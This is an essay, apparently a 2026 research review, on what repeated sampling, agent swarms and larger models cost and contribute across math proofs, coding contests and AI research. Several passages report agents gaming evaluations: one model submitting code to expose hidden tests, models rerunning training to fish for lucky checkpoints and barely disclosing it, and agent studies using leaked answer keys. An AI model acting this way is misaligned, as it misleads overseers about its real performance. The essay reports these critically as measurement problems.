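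The cost of the text the agents read is harder to estimate, because OpenAI published only the number of output tokens. If the agents read ten tokens for each one they wrote, input would add $1.3 million at Astra's price for cached text (text the system has already processed), or $13 million at the full input price. The internal model is more capable than Astra and may cost more to run. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars", which is consistent with these estimates.

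OpenAI had also tried the other open Millennium problems and several easier ones. All these efforts together used about 300 billion output tokens. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that these tokens would cost $15 million at Astra's price. This larger sum is closer to the cost per success in the formula, since nobody knew in advance which problem the agents would solve. Neither figure includes the cost of training the model.

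If a mathematician costs $250,000 a year, $6.5 million would pay for 26 years of work. But nobody knows whether that would have been enough to solve the problem, which had already been open for about 90 years. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, so they had access to decades of research whose cost is not included in the $6.5 million.

A related problem, the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, offers a closer human comparison. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge worked on this line of research for almost a year, with heavy use of AI, and solved a version in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Two full-time salaries for a year would be about $500,000. Nearly 100 OpenAI agents solved the version without an outside force in about 50 hours. If 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours on Navier–Stokes, the output tokens cost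 about $7.40 per agent-hour. At that rate, the Euler run would cost about $37,000, and at five times the rate, less than $200,000. The comparison is rough because the two results are different.

After the agents found the Navier–Stokes proof, GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify it in Lean. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours. Cook starts from a 2005 rule of thumb of 40 hours per textbook page, assumes a research page takes 20 times as long, and multiplies by the 166 pages of the Navier–Stokes paper. At $125 an hour, the work would cost $16.6 million.

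Cook concludes that the cost fell by four orders of magnitude, but this compares hours of human labor with the AI's elapsed hours. OpenAI did not say how many agents or tokens the formalization took. A reader commenting on Cook's post guessed that it used $1 million to $2 million of computing. If that is right, the cost fell about tenfold. The factor of 20 for research papers is also a guess.

### When a smaller model is cheaper

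A company with a fixed budget can buy a few attempts from a large model or many from a small one. Write L for the large model and S for the small one. The small model costs less per success when

p_L / p_S < (a_L + c) / (a_S + c)

OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra and $10 for a smaller model, GPT-6 Sol. If both write the same number of tokens per attempt and checking is free, Sol is cheaper per success if its success rate is more than a fifth of Astra's. But if the attempts cost $5 and $1 and an expert has to read each one for $2,000, the totals are $2,005 for Astra and $2,001 for Sol. Astra is then cheaper per success if its success rate is more than about 1.002 times Sol's. Making many attempts with a small model therefore makes sense mainly when checking is cheap.

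Long problems also favor the larger model. Suppose the large model gets each step right 90% of the time, the small model gets each step right 80% of the time, and an attempt with the small model costs a fifth as much. On a 10-step problem, their success rates are 35% and 11%, so the small model is cheaper per success. On a 20-step problem, the rates are 12% and 1.2%, so the large model is cheaper.

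Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, applied this trade to the design of new models. A model with N parameters needs about 2N arithmetic operations to produce a token. For answers of equal length, a budget of C operations per token therefore allows

k = C / (2N)

attempts. The computation for one attempt by a 70-billion-parameter model would buy 70 attempts by a model with one billion. Roberts and colleagues fitted formulas to 106 models and found that developers who plan to sample repeatedly should train a smaller model on far more text than usual. The standard rule is about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. They then trained small models this way, and these did better than models trained by the standard rule when both had the same budget for attempts.

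All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the eight tests were simple enough for models of that size. Roberts and colleagues measured coverage, which in effect assumes a free and perfect checker. Their results are therefore weak evidence about expert work, where a small model may have almost no chance of success and checking can be the main expense.

A system can also use a large model only for the hardest parts of a job. Lin describes in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* how Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, had swarms of agents rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual. Planning agents divided up the job and worker agents wrote the code. Every combination of models eventually passed the whole test suite, but the cost ranged from $1,339 to $10,565. The most expensive run used GPT-5.5 for everything, and its workers alone cost $9,373. In the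 cheapest run, Claude Opus 4.8 planned and a cheaper model, Composer 2.5, did the rest, and the workers cost $411.

The price per token did not reliably predict the total cost of a job. Claude Fable 5 costs about twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, yet planning with it cost slightly less because it wrote far fewer tokens. But the workers under Fable 5 used several times as many tokens as those under Opus 4.8, so the whole run cost substantially more. Lin also found that reviewing work cost much less than producing it, and that reviewers with different information or different models caught different errors.

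### Whether agents' costs rise faster than their abilities

METR measures an agent's ability by its time horizon, the length of software task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord divides the cost of running a model at its horizon by the length of the task to get an hourly rate to compare with a wage. If horizons and costs both triple each year, the hourly rate stays the same. If costs rise faster than horizons, agents become less competitive with people even as they learn to do longer tasks.

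Using a METR chart from 2025, Ord estimated that human software engineers cost about $120 an hour. At their cheapest task lengths, AI models ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3. Their hourly cost was much higher on longer tasks. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so the total cost rose from about $10 to $240 for a task less than three times as long. o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, where it failed half the time.

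Ord finds moderate evidence that the hourly rate is rising exponentially with each generation of models. If so, the newest models may be able to do long tasks some time before anyone can afford to use them for that work.

There is stronger evidence that costs rise as one model is pushed further than that they rise between generations. Ord had data on only a few models, and METR had estimated the prices of the most expensive ones from an older model's prices. The method probably also overstates the cost of a typical task. METR's chart shows the most an agent may spend on each task. That limit has to be high enough for tasks longer than the model's horizon, because the horizon depends partly on successes at those tasks, even if the agent finishes most shorter tasks for far less.

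### Chips, memory and work that has to wait

Even for a company with plenty of money, chips limit how many agents it can run. The Navier–Stokes agents together wrote about 410,000 tokens per second. Large models also need a lot of fast memory. In a forum comment, Nesov estimated that Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5, the largest leading models at the time, probably had several trillion parameters and needed several terabytes of high-bandwidth memory in each group of linked chips to run efficiently.

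Chips running one search are not available for another. After the Euler result, OpenAI moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a similar example from training. When new security rules cut the chips assigned to Astra-class models by 59% in one week in August, work on other models used about 85% of the freed capacity.

More agents also cannot speed up steps that have to happen in order. If a tenth of a job is sequential and the rest divides perfectly, ten agents finish in 19% of the time one agent would need, and 10,000 agents still need just over 10%. The Navier–Stokes work divided well enough to benefit from many agents, since one agent writing at the same average speed would have needed about a century to produce as many tokens. But the final Lean verification still had to wait for a finished proof.

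### Experiments that cannot be copied cheaply

In AI research, the check is often a training run. If testing an idea takes 1,000 chips for a week, at $3 per chip-hour, the test costs about $500,000, however little it cost to generate the idea. Testing one such idea from each of 10,000 agents would cost about $5 billion. Researchers can try ideas on small models first, but this is another imperfect filter, because some improvements disappear in larger models and others appear only there.

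In the OpenAI figures that Naam cites, tokens per researcher grew 124-fold and experiments grew 1.6-fold, so tokens per experiment rose about 78-fold. Some of the extra tokens went to other work, since OpenAI's agents also fix bugs, monitor training runs and answer technical questions. But the agents don't account for all of the extra experiments, because OpenAI's supply of computing power grew too. The company calls compute "another gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink.

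Agents also take up researchers' time. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, researchers had to step in at least once on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. By mid-August the median researcher was using over $600 of agent time a day, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. The heaviest users spend up to $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). It is hard to estimate what the same progress would have cost with people alone, because most benchmarks of AI research have no human score for comparison, or only one from 8 or 40 hours of work (METR, 2026).

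Physical experiments are even harder to multiply. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), argues that the cost of producing hypotheses is approaching zero, while the cost of testing them will probably stay high without major investments in laboratories. Computers can now predict millions of new crystal structures, for example, but someone still has to make the materials and measure their properties. Some theories in physics can be tested only at a few enormous facilities, such as the Large Hadron Collider.

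Drug development is an extreme case. Tomašev and colleagues cite an estimate of $2.6 billion to bring a new drug to market, and the inflation-adjusted cost has roughly doubled every nine years. Suppose that testing a candidate drug costs $100 million and one in ten succeeds. Each success then costs $1 billion. Generating ideas for free would hardly lower that cost, but AI that judged better which candidates to test, and so raised the success rate to 20%, would halve it.

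Tomašev and colleagues recommend using simulations and existing data to discard weak ideas before testing the rest, but both can mislead. Health records can show that patients who took a drug recovered more often, but not that the drug was the reason. Simulations simplify the physical world, and AI agents are good at finding solutions that score well only because of a simulation's flaws.

Some physical tests may become cheaper. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude, and AI can already do some laboratory work. Clark describes SciUniverse, a benchmark of 92 tasks, such as producing a fluorescent protein and interpreting measurements, in a partly automated laboratory. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 45.3% of the tasks at an average cost of $40.61 per task, or about $90 for each one it passed.

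Clinical trials are harder to speed up because they need volunteers and enough time to see whether a treatment works. Tomašev and colleagues note that AI could even make recruitment harder. As treatments become more personalized, fewer patients qualify for each trial, and it takes longer to find enough of them for a reliable result.

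## Results where answers can be checked cheaply

A computer can test a programming contest entry in seconds, and Lean can check a formal mathematical proof, so neither requires laboratories or volunteers. Patel, Naam and Wei all expect AI to succeed in fields where answers are this easy to check, so success alone does not show which of them is right. It matters more whether the success came from extra attempts or from better models.

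### From a million programs to fifty submissions

In 2022, AlphaCode wrote about 100,000 programs for each problem on Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests. It grouped programs that behaved alike, ranked the groups and submitted ten programs. It performed about as well as the median participant, according to *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025). AlphaCode's successor, AlphaCode 2, wrote up to a million programs per problem, chose among them more carefully and beat 85% of participants.

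OpenAI entered o1-ioi, a reasoning model with extra training for programming contests, in the 2024 IOI. To choose among up to 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, the system grouped them by behavior and applied rules of thumb. It narrowly missed a bronze within the official submission limit, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). Samadi and colleagues report that OpenAI's next model, o3, reached gold level with about a tenth as many programs and a simpler way of choosing among them.

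A year later, OpenAI's system finished ahead of all but five of the 330 human contestants at the 2025 IOI. It had the same limit of 50 submissions per problem, and OpenAI had not trained a model specifically for the contest, according to The Decoder (2025). OpenAI did not disclose how much computation the system used or how it chose its submissions.

At the 2025 International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems, one more than the best human team. GPT-5 and an experimental model wrote programs, and the experimental model chose which to submit. Willison (2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher who said that the first submission was correct on 11 problems and that the hardest problem took nine submissions. Under contest rules, the eight rejected submissions would have added 160 minutes of penalty time. The models could also compile and test programs before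 submitting them, so they may have discarded many more programs. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 problems and would have placed second among the university teams.

### Separating the model from the attempts

Because the leading companies kept their methods secret, Samadi and colleagues at NVIDIA built an open system and measured what each part contributed. The system had gpt-oss-120b write up to 5,000 programs for each part of the 2025 IOI problems. The model also wrote 100 programs to generate test inputs and 100 to check whether an input follows the problem's rules. The system kept an input if at least 75% of the checking programs accepted it. It then ran all the candidate programs on the remaining inputs and grouped those with identical outputs. The model compared programs from different groups in pairs, and the system submitted up to 50 programs per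 problem, starting with the groups that had won most often.

With 50 programs per part, the system scored 332 points. With 5,000 it scored 447, just above the gold threshold of 438. This gain depended on how the system chose which programs to submit. Picking submissions at random from the same 5,000 programs gave 300 points, and ranking groups of programs by majority vote gave 314, both lower than the score with 50 programs.

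In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, several of the same researchers later compared the effects of more attempts and better training. The table gives a small model's scores out of 600 on the 2025 IOI problems.

| Model | One attempt | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before extra training | 130 | 272 |
| After extra training | 291 | 461 |

The trained model scored higher with one attempt than the untrained model did with 200. Training also increased the gain from making 200 attempts instead of one, from 142 points to 170. The scores are based on the best result for each part of a problem, so the figures for 200 attempts assume unlimited submissions.

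Most of the training gain came from imitating 1.2 million worked solutions by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Reinforcement learning raised the single-attempt score only from 280 to 291. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding that a stronger teacher can expand the range of problems a model can solve.

The researchers then added iteration. In each of five rounds, the model wrote up to 200 programs and the system submitted ten that differed from one another. The next round's instructions included the best scores so far and three earlier programs. The small model's score rose from 361 points after the first round to 468 after the fifth, and a much larger model's score rose from 344 to 502. The larger model had led by only about 13 points with a single attempt, so its single-attempt score was of little use in predicting how much more it would gain from feedback.

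Feedback helped less on ICPC problems, where a program gets no credit unless it passes every test. The larger model solved an average of 9.0 problems at first and 9.6 after two rounds, then stopped improving.

### The contests of 2026

In July 2026, an OpenAI system competed against 12 of the world's best programmers at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo. In the algorithm division, it solved all five problems, including two that nobody else solved, and scored 8,300 points; the best human scored 4,300. It also won the other division, in which contestants keep improving a solution to an open-ended task. A year earlier, OpenAI's models came second in that division and were not good enough to enter the algorithm division, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

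After two hours, the system had failed several times at the two hardest problems. It solved one after about three hours and the other later in the contest. Failed attempts did little harm, because AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) imposed a five-minute penalty for an incorrect attempt and used these penalties only to break ties.

But persistence alone was not enough. Borys Minaiev of OpenAI described the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6, with a little software around it to let it use more computation. The Decoder reports that he told viewers OpenAI could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier.

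The NVIDIA team ran a version of its larger model during the 2026 IOI, before the problems became public. Under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions, the model scored 535.4 out of 600, above the best human score of 498.27 and the gold threshold of 361.12. The result was unofficial, and the organizers did not supervise the run.

By October, the best models no longer needed a batch of competing programs. Vals AI's *IOI* (2026) gives a single agent each problem from three years of the contest. The agent can write and test programs as it works, but it is not shown its official score and must submit one final program. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra earned full marks on all three years, including 2026, whose problems appeared after the models had finished training. The average cost per problem was $5.31 for Gemini 4 Argon and $6.50 for GPT-6 Astra.

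Even a single attempt of this kind takes a lot of computation. GPT-6 Astra used almost a million tokens per problem and Gemini 4 Argon used over eight million, presumably many of them to try ideas and fix mistakes. In *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026), GPT-5.5, at medium reasoning effort, had to write each program in one go, without a chance to test and revise it. It scored below the average human contestant on all but one of the IOI tasks in the comparison. GPT-5.5 is also an older model, so the gap between it and the newer models does not isolate the effect of testing and revising.

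Over four years, top results improved while the number of separate programs used to produce each one fell enormously. This supports Naam's view that the underlying model limits what sampling can achieve. But that limit rose from the level of the median participant to beyond that of the human champions, which is the kind of progress Patel expects. With sampling, a model could often do what the next model would do in one attempt.

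### Olympiad proofs and FrontierMath

Solutions at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) are written proofs, so a system without Lean has to use a model to judge its proofs before submitting one. AlphaProof avoided this in 2024 by working in Lean. In 2025, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think wrote five complete proofs and scored 35 out of 42. According to Google DeepMind (2025), IMO coordinators graded them by the same criteria as the students' work. Willison notes in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that OpenAI's model solved the same five problems and missed the same one. Five human contestants had perfect scores that year.

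*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) shows more clearly how many attempts such a score can take. NVIDIA's open model first wrote 128 proofs for each problem, then checked and refined them over several rounds. Human experts graded its solutions to the 2025 IMO problems at 35 out of 42, the same score as the two companies' secret systems. It also scored 41 out of 42 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad.

AI systems achieved their first perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in July 2026. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026) attributes perfect scores to systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu. Only seven of the 666 human contestants received full marks, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Readers cannot tell from a perfect score how many proofs a system discarded before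 submitting its answers.

Progress was even faster on Tier 4, the hardest level of FrontierMath. The best model scored about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025, the news site QbitAI reported, and GPT-6 Astra scored about 98% in September 2026. Some of the rise came from Epoch AI's corrections to the benchmark, but repeated attempts by GPT-5 had achieved much less, even on the three easier tiers.

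### The Navier–Stokes run

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how viscous fluids such as water and honey move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smoothly can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that such a flow can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. This settles the Millennium Prize problem, although the case without an outside force was still open in September, when Aaronson (2026) wrote about the result in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*.

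On September 1, 2026, OpenAI heard a rumor that someone had solved two Millennium problems. It had been training a new internal model since August 28 and had seen a large jump in its mathematical ability, so it decided to try the model on every open Millennium problem and a few others.

OpenAI divided the agents into groups of different sizes. Agents could message others in their group, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions. Versions A and B state that flows with no outside force stay smooth, while C and D state that flows can break down under a smooth outside force. OpenAI gave A and B to some groups and C and D to others, so it didn't have to guess in advance which versions the agents could prove.

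The easier problems included a similar question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked together for about 50 hours and proved that these equations can also produce a singularity, here without an outside force. The result surprised OpenAI's researchers, who decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target. They moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution to build on. When a further-trained version of the model became available, they switched the agents to it.

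The researchers had encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later, they used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the most useful findings from each group, and wrote follow-up instructions based on them. Dan Roberts, an OpenAI researcher, compared this to "a bumblebee cross-pollinating across different groups", according to TechSpot. The group that found the proof had received such instructions and contained about 10,000 agents. It finished on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and verifying it.

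The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes. If 10,000 agents sent them all, each sent about 270, or one for every 48,000 tokens it wrote. They evidently did far more work on their own than in conversation. Patel put their total output at 4,000 years of full-time human thinking.

This run combined elements of three methods from earlier sections. The separate groups resembled parallel sampling, the messages within each group made it a swarm, and the follow-up instructions added iteration.

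### What people contributed

OpenAI's researchers chose the problems, assigned the versions and decided when to pass findings between groups. They also recognized that the Euler result made Navier–Stokes worth the whole effort. The agents wrote the proof, but the researchers' decisions determined where billions of tokens went.

The agents also benefited from an unusually good starting point. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They build an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution of the equations, and combine them into a new solution that contains a singularity. Combining the layers could make the outside force too irregular for the prize problem, so the remaining step was to keep that force smooth. The problem was therefore probably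 much closer to a solution in 2026 than one would expect after 90 years.

Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on the same approach. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method. In Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied that their work had influenced the company's. He said the agents had solved the Euler problem by completely different means, though the Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. The company cannot rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

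Regardless of who is right in the dispute, the rumor was useful because it suggested that AI could now solve problems this difficult, and therefore that a very expensive search might succeed. People choosing among open problems usually have no such hint.

The agents solved only one of the six Millennium problems that were open when the run started. Work outside Navier–Stokes, including the successful Euler effort, used about 170 billion of the 300 billion output tokens. OpenAI moved agents away from the other five problems before the run ended, so one success in six is not a fair estimate of the model's ability. But describing only the winning group would make the method look more reliable than it was.

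### Later results in autumn 2026

In October, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that any method for solving 3-SAT must take time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of setting a list of variables to true or false so that a set of short conditions all hold. OpenAI released a refutation on October 26 with a proof checked in Lean, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described. Anthropic posted its own refutation and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input.

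Two companies' models succeeded so close together that luck is a less likely explanation. If each company's effort had only a one in a thousand chance of success, two successes would be very surprising. But each effort might have included thousands of failed attempts, and news of one company's progress might have encouraged the other, as the rumor did with Navier–Stokes.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November, also with the help of AI. OpenAI's agents had tried this Millennium problem in September without success. The improvement over two months might have come from a stronger model, more computation or a better starting idea, and the proof alone doesn't show which.

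Also in November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method for finding minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points in a network. The method's running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, and it makes no random choices. Computer scientists had looked for such a method for decades. The researchers wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically GPT-6.2 Astra, and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them. The public can use this model, so the result is some evidence that major discoveries no longer require a company's internal model. It is weaker evidence about the role of sampling, because even a small team can ask a model the same question many times.

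No count of failed attempts appears to be public for any of these three results. They show what AI can now discover, but they provide little evidence of how much repeated attempts contributed.

### The comparison that is missing

NVIDIA's table of IOI scores covers a weaker and a stronger model, each with few and many attempts. For Navier–Stokes, the only result is for a strong internal model with a huge number of agents. To make the same comparison, OpenAI would have to run 100 agents with the internal model, 100 with GPT-6 Astra and 10,000 with GPT-6 Astra. To learn whether communication mattered, it would also have to run 10,000 agents that could not exchange messages.

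The internal model used about 100 agents for the Euler result, so it did not need thousands to solve a major open problem. The larger group may have made the Navier–Stokes proof possible or may only have made it faster. A smaller run on the same problem would show which, and the Euler result is only a partial substitute for that test. Patel was surprised that the larger group could work together without losing more efficiency, but added that the loss might have been large.

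Buckmaster and Alpöge used publicly available models for their Euler proof, so models weaker than OpenAI's could get close to the prize problem when two mathematicians guided them for most of a year. OpenAI replaced much of that guidance with a stronger model and thousands of agents. Because it changed both at once, and changed the model again during the run, it is unclear how much each contributed.

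Even a full set of comparisons would need to be repeated, because one success in one run is compatible with a success rate as low as about 5%. Results from rerunning the problem now would also be hard to interpret, since the solution is public and any new model may have learned it in training. A cleaner experiment would use several unsolved problems, with the model and total number of tokens fixed in advance and the failures published along with the successes.

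## Results where answers must be judged

Most research and professional work has no equivalent of Lean, so people have to judge whether an attempt succeeded. AI research is a partial exception because a computer can measure how well a newly trained model performs, but researchers still have to decide which idea to test, whether an improvement is real and whether it matters.

### Short tries and long projects

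METR's RE-Bench (2024) compared AI agents with human experts on AI research engineering tasks. Agents that made many short attempts beat the experts when both had little time, but lost when both had a lot. This is probably because a person spends the first hours understanding the problem, while an agent can make several attempts in that time and keep the best. With more time, the person can build on what they have learned, unlike an agent that keeps starting over.

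Agents can now remain competitive for much longer, as Opus 5.5 did over 40 hours in TasteVal. But TasteVal still ends in a score, and longer and more open-ended tasks are harder to score.

METR's attempt in June to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks shows how uncertain these comparisons have become (METR, 2026). The model often cheated, for example by submitting code designed to reveal a task's hidden tests. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours when it excluded those attempts (95% interval 13 to 11,400 hours). METR considers none of these figures robust. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) describes the abilities that matter for AI research as improving fast and getting harder to measure.

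### Rediscovering a training method

A more demanding test is to have an agent do a whole research project, from the idea to the write-up. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes one such test, InnovationEval, in which Epoch AI asked agents to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. Post-training is the stage in which developers teach a model to do useful work after it has learned to predict text. Epoch AI compared the agents' results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-invented method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

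GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. At equal training time, and without changes that broke the rules, it achieved 15%, and even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

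Both models also inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best. Suppose a useless method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will on average score about 1.5 points above the method's true level, making the method look like an improvement. Fable 5 wrote that some of its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). It mentioned these reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its own at all.

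With best-of-n sampling, the best of many attempts at an open problem in mathematics is a real proof, but the best run of a noisy experiment may just be the luckiest, and someone has to repeat the experiment to find out. Owen and Bye point out that having to check everything the agents report makes them much less useful to researchers.

### Research papers without an answer key

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' authors, who knew the questions far better than an ordinary reviewer would, then graded the results.

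The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. According to *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the authors gave the agents' papers scores of 2 and 1 on a six-point scale, both clear rejections. The agents misjudged what a publishable paper requires, drifted from their instructions and kept poor track of their resources. They also kept using approaches that weren't working, and responded unimaginatively when they found flaws in the research design. A second test with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and different software produced the same kinds of failure.

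Two papers are a small sample, and authors may be hard on an approach that differs from their own. Passing ordinary peer review can also be weak evidence of quality. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) reports that The AI Scientist, a system that does everything from choosing an idea to writing the paper, produced a manuscript that passed the first round of review at a machine-learning workshop. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so an average paper would probably have passed too.

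FrontierML, a benchmark released in November, has 25 machine-learning research challenges in which agents design their own experiments and choose their measures of success. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that, given 12 hours and access to H100 chips, all five models tested fell below the target.

### Everyday work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI has tested models on less ambitious tasks from its own work, and the results are better but still uneven. Hong and colleagues found that models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. When Fable 5.1 designed a graphic from examples of Epoch AI's style, it crammed in so much information that the chart was hard to read, while a human designer made a simple one. Fable 5.1 was good enough at basic charts that Epoch AI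 dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it.

In November's round, Hong found that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models analyzed a data center about as well as a contractor would, but fell short of the employee standard.

On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. Relying on first attempts should be fairly easy to fix, because a developer can make a model try again. Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work, which is harder to fix. A model with that bias could produce a hundred drafts without recognizing what is wrong with all of them.

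### What 936 agents published

In the largest experiment of this kind, 35 human laboratories ran 936 agents over twelve weeks. A preprint led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers, describes the experiment, and *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) gives a detailed account of it. People provided the hardware, budgets and topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents wrote 936 studies, reviewed one another's work and exchanged about 9,500 messages. Most of the studies trained or tested small language models, so other agents could check the results by running the code.

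The agents were good at this kind of checking. Their audits recalculated headline findings from the saved data and reproduced every one they tested. In the last week, one laboratory founded a journal with an agent as editor. The editor read the code behind three submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answer key, another gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and the third replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent found leaked answers in its own study and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%.

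Reviewers that read only the text did much worse. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. Reading alone therefore could not separate serious objections from empty ones. An editor did so by turning 276 criticisms into programs and running them on the data. The criticisms labeled major overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases.

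Agents also struggled to interpret correct numbers. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that there was no effect, even though the experiment might have been too small to find one. At one point, agents plotted thousands of errors from an overloaded server and described them as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

In the preprint's blind comparison with 202 human preprints, two Gemini models rated the agents' papers about two points higher on a ten-point scale for rigor and for not overstating their claims. Human papers scored 0.39 points higher for novelty and 0.30 for significance. These ratings call for caution because the same project found that judges who read only text, as these did, were unreliable. The agents' overall lead also came entirely from one laboratory with a structured process for replicating results.

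The second comparison covers continual learning, the problem of teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. Of 166 human papers accepted at major conferences, 90% introduced something new, such as a method, benchmark or phenomenon, compared with 20% of the agents' 125 main studies on the subject. People proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method in 76% of their papers, and agents did so in 11% of their studies. This comparison favors people because conferences had rejected the weaker human papers, while the agents' studies went through no such selection.

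Of the 125 studies, 25 (20%) contained something new, and about 14 (11%) beat the strongest existing method. For someone who needs only one good idea, a low average might not matter much if a reliable judge could pick out those studies with little effort. But the agents rarely built on the best work. Their citation chains did not exceed the length expected by chance, and in controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores crowded around an early leader instead of exploring.

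### Faster research at Anthropic

Agents that fail at research on their own may still make human researchers much faster. The best evidence is the assessment that Patel cites, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

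The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR's overall judgment of about twice the earlier rate is therefore uncertain, and METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

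Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos models, and then returned to its old rate, but that the acceleration is much clearer when internal models are included.

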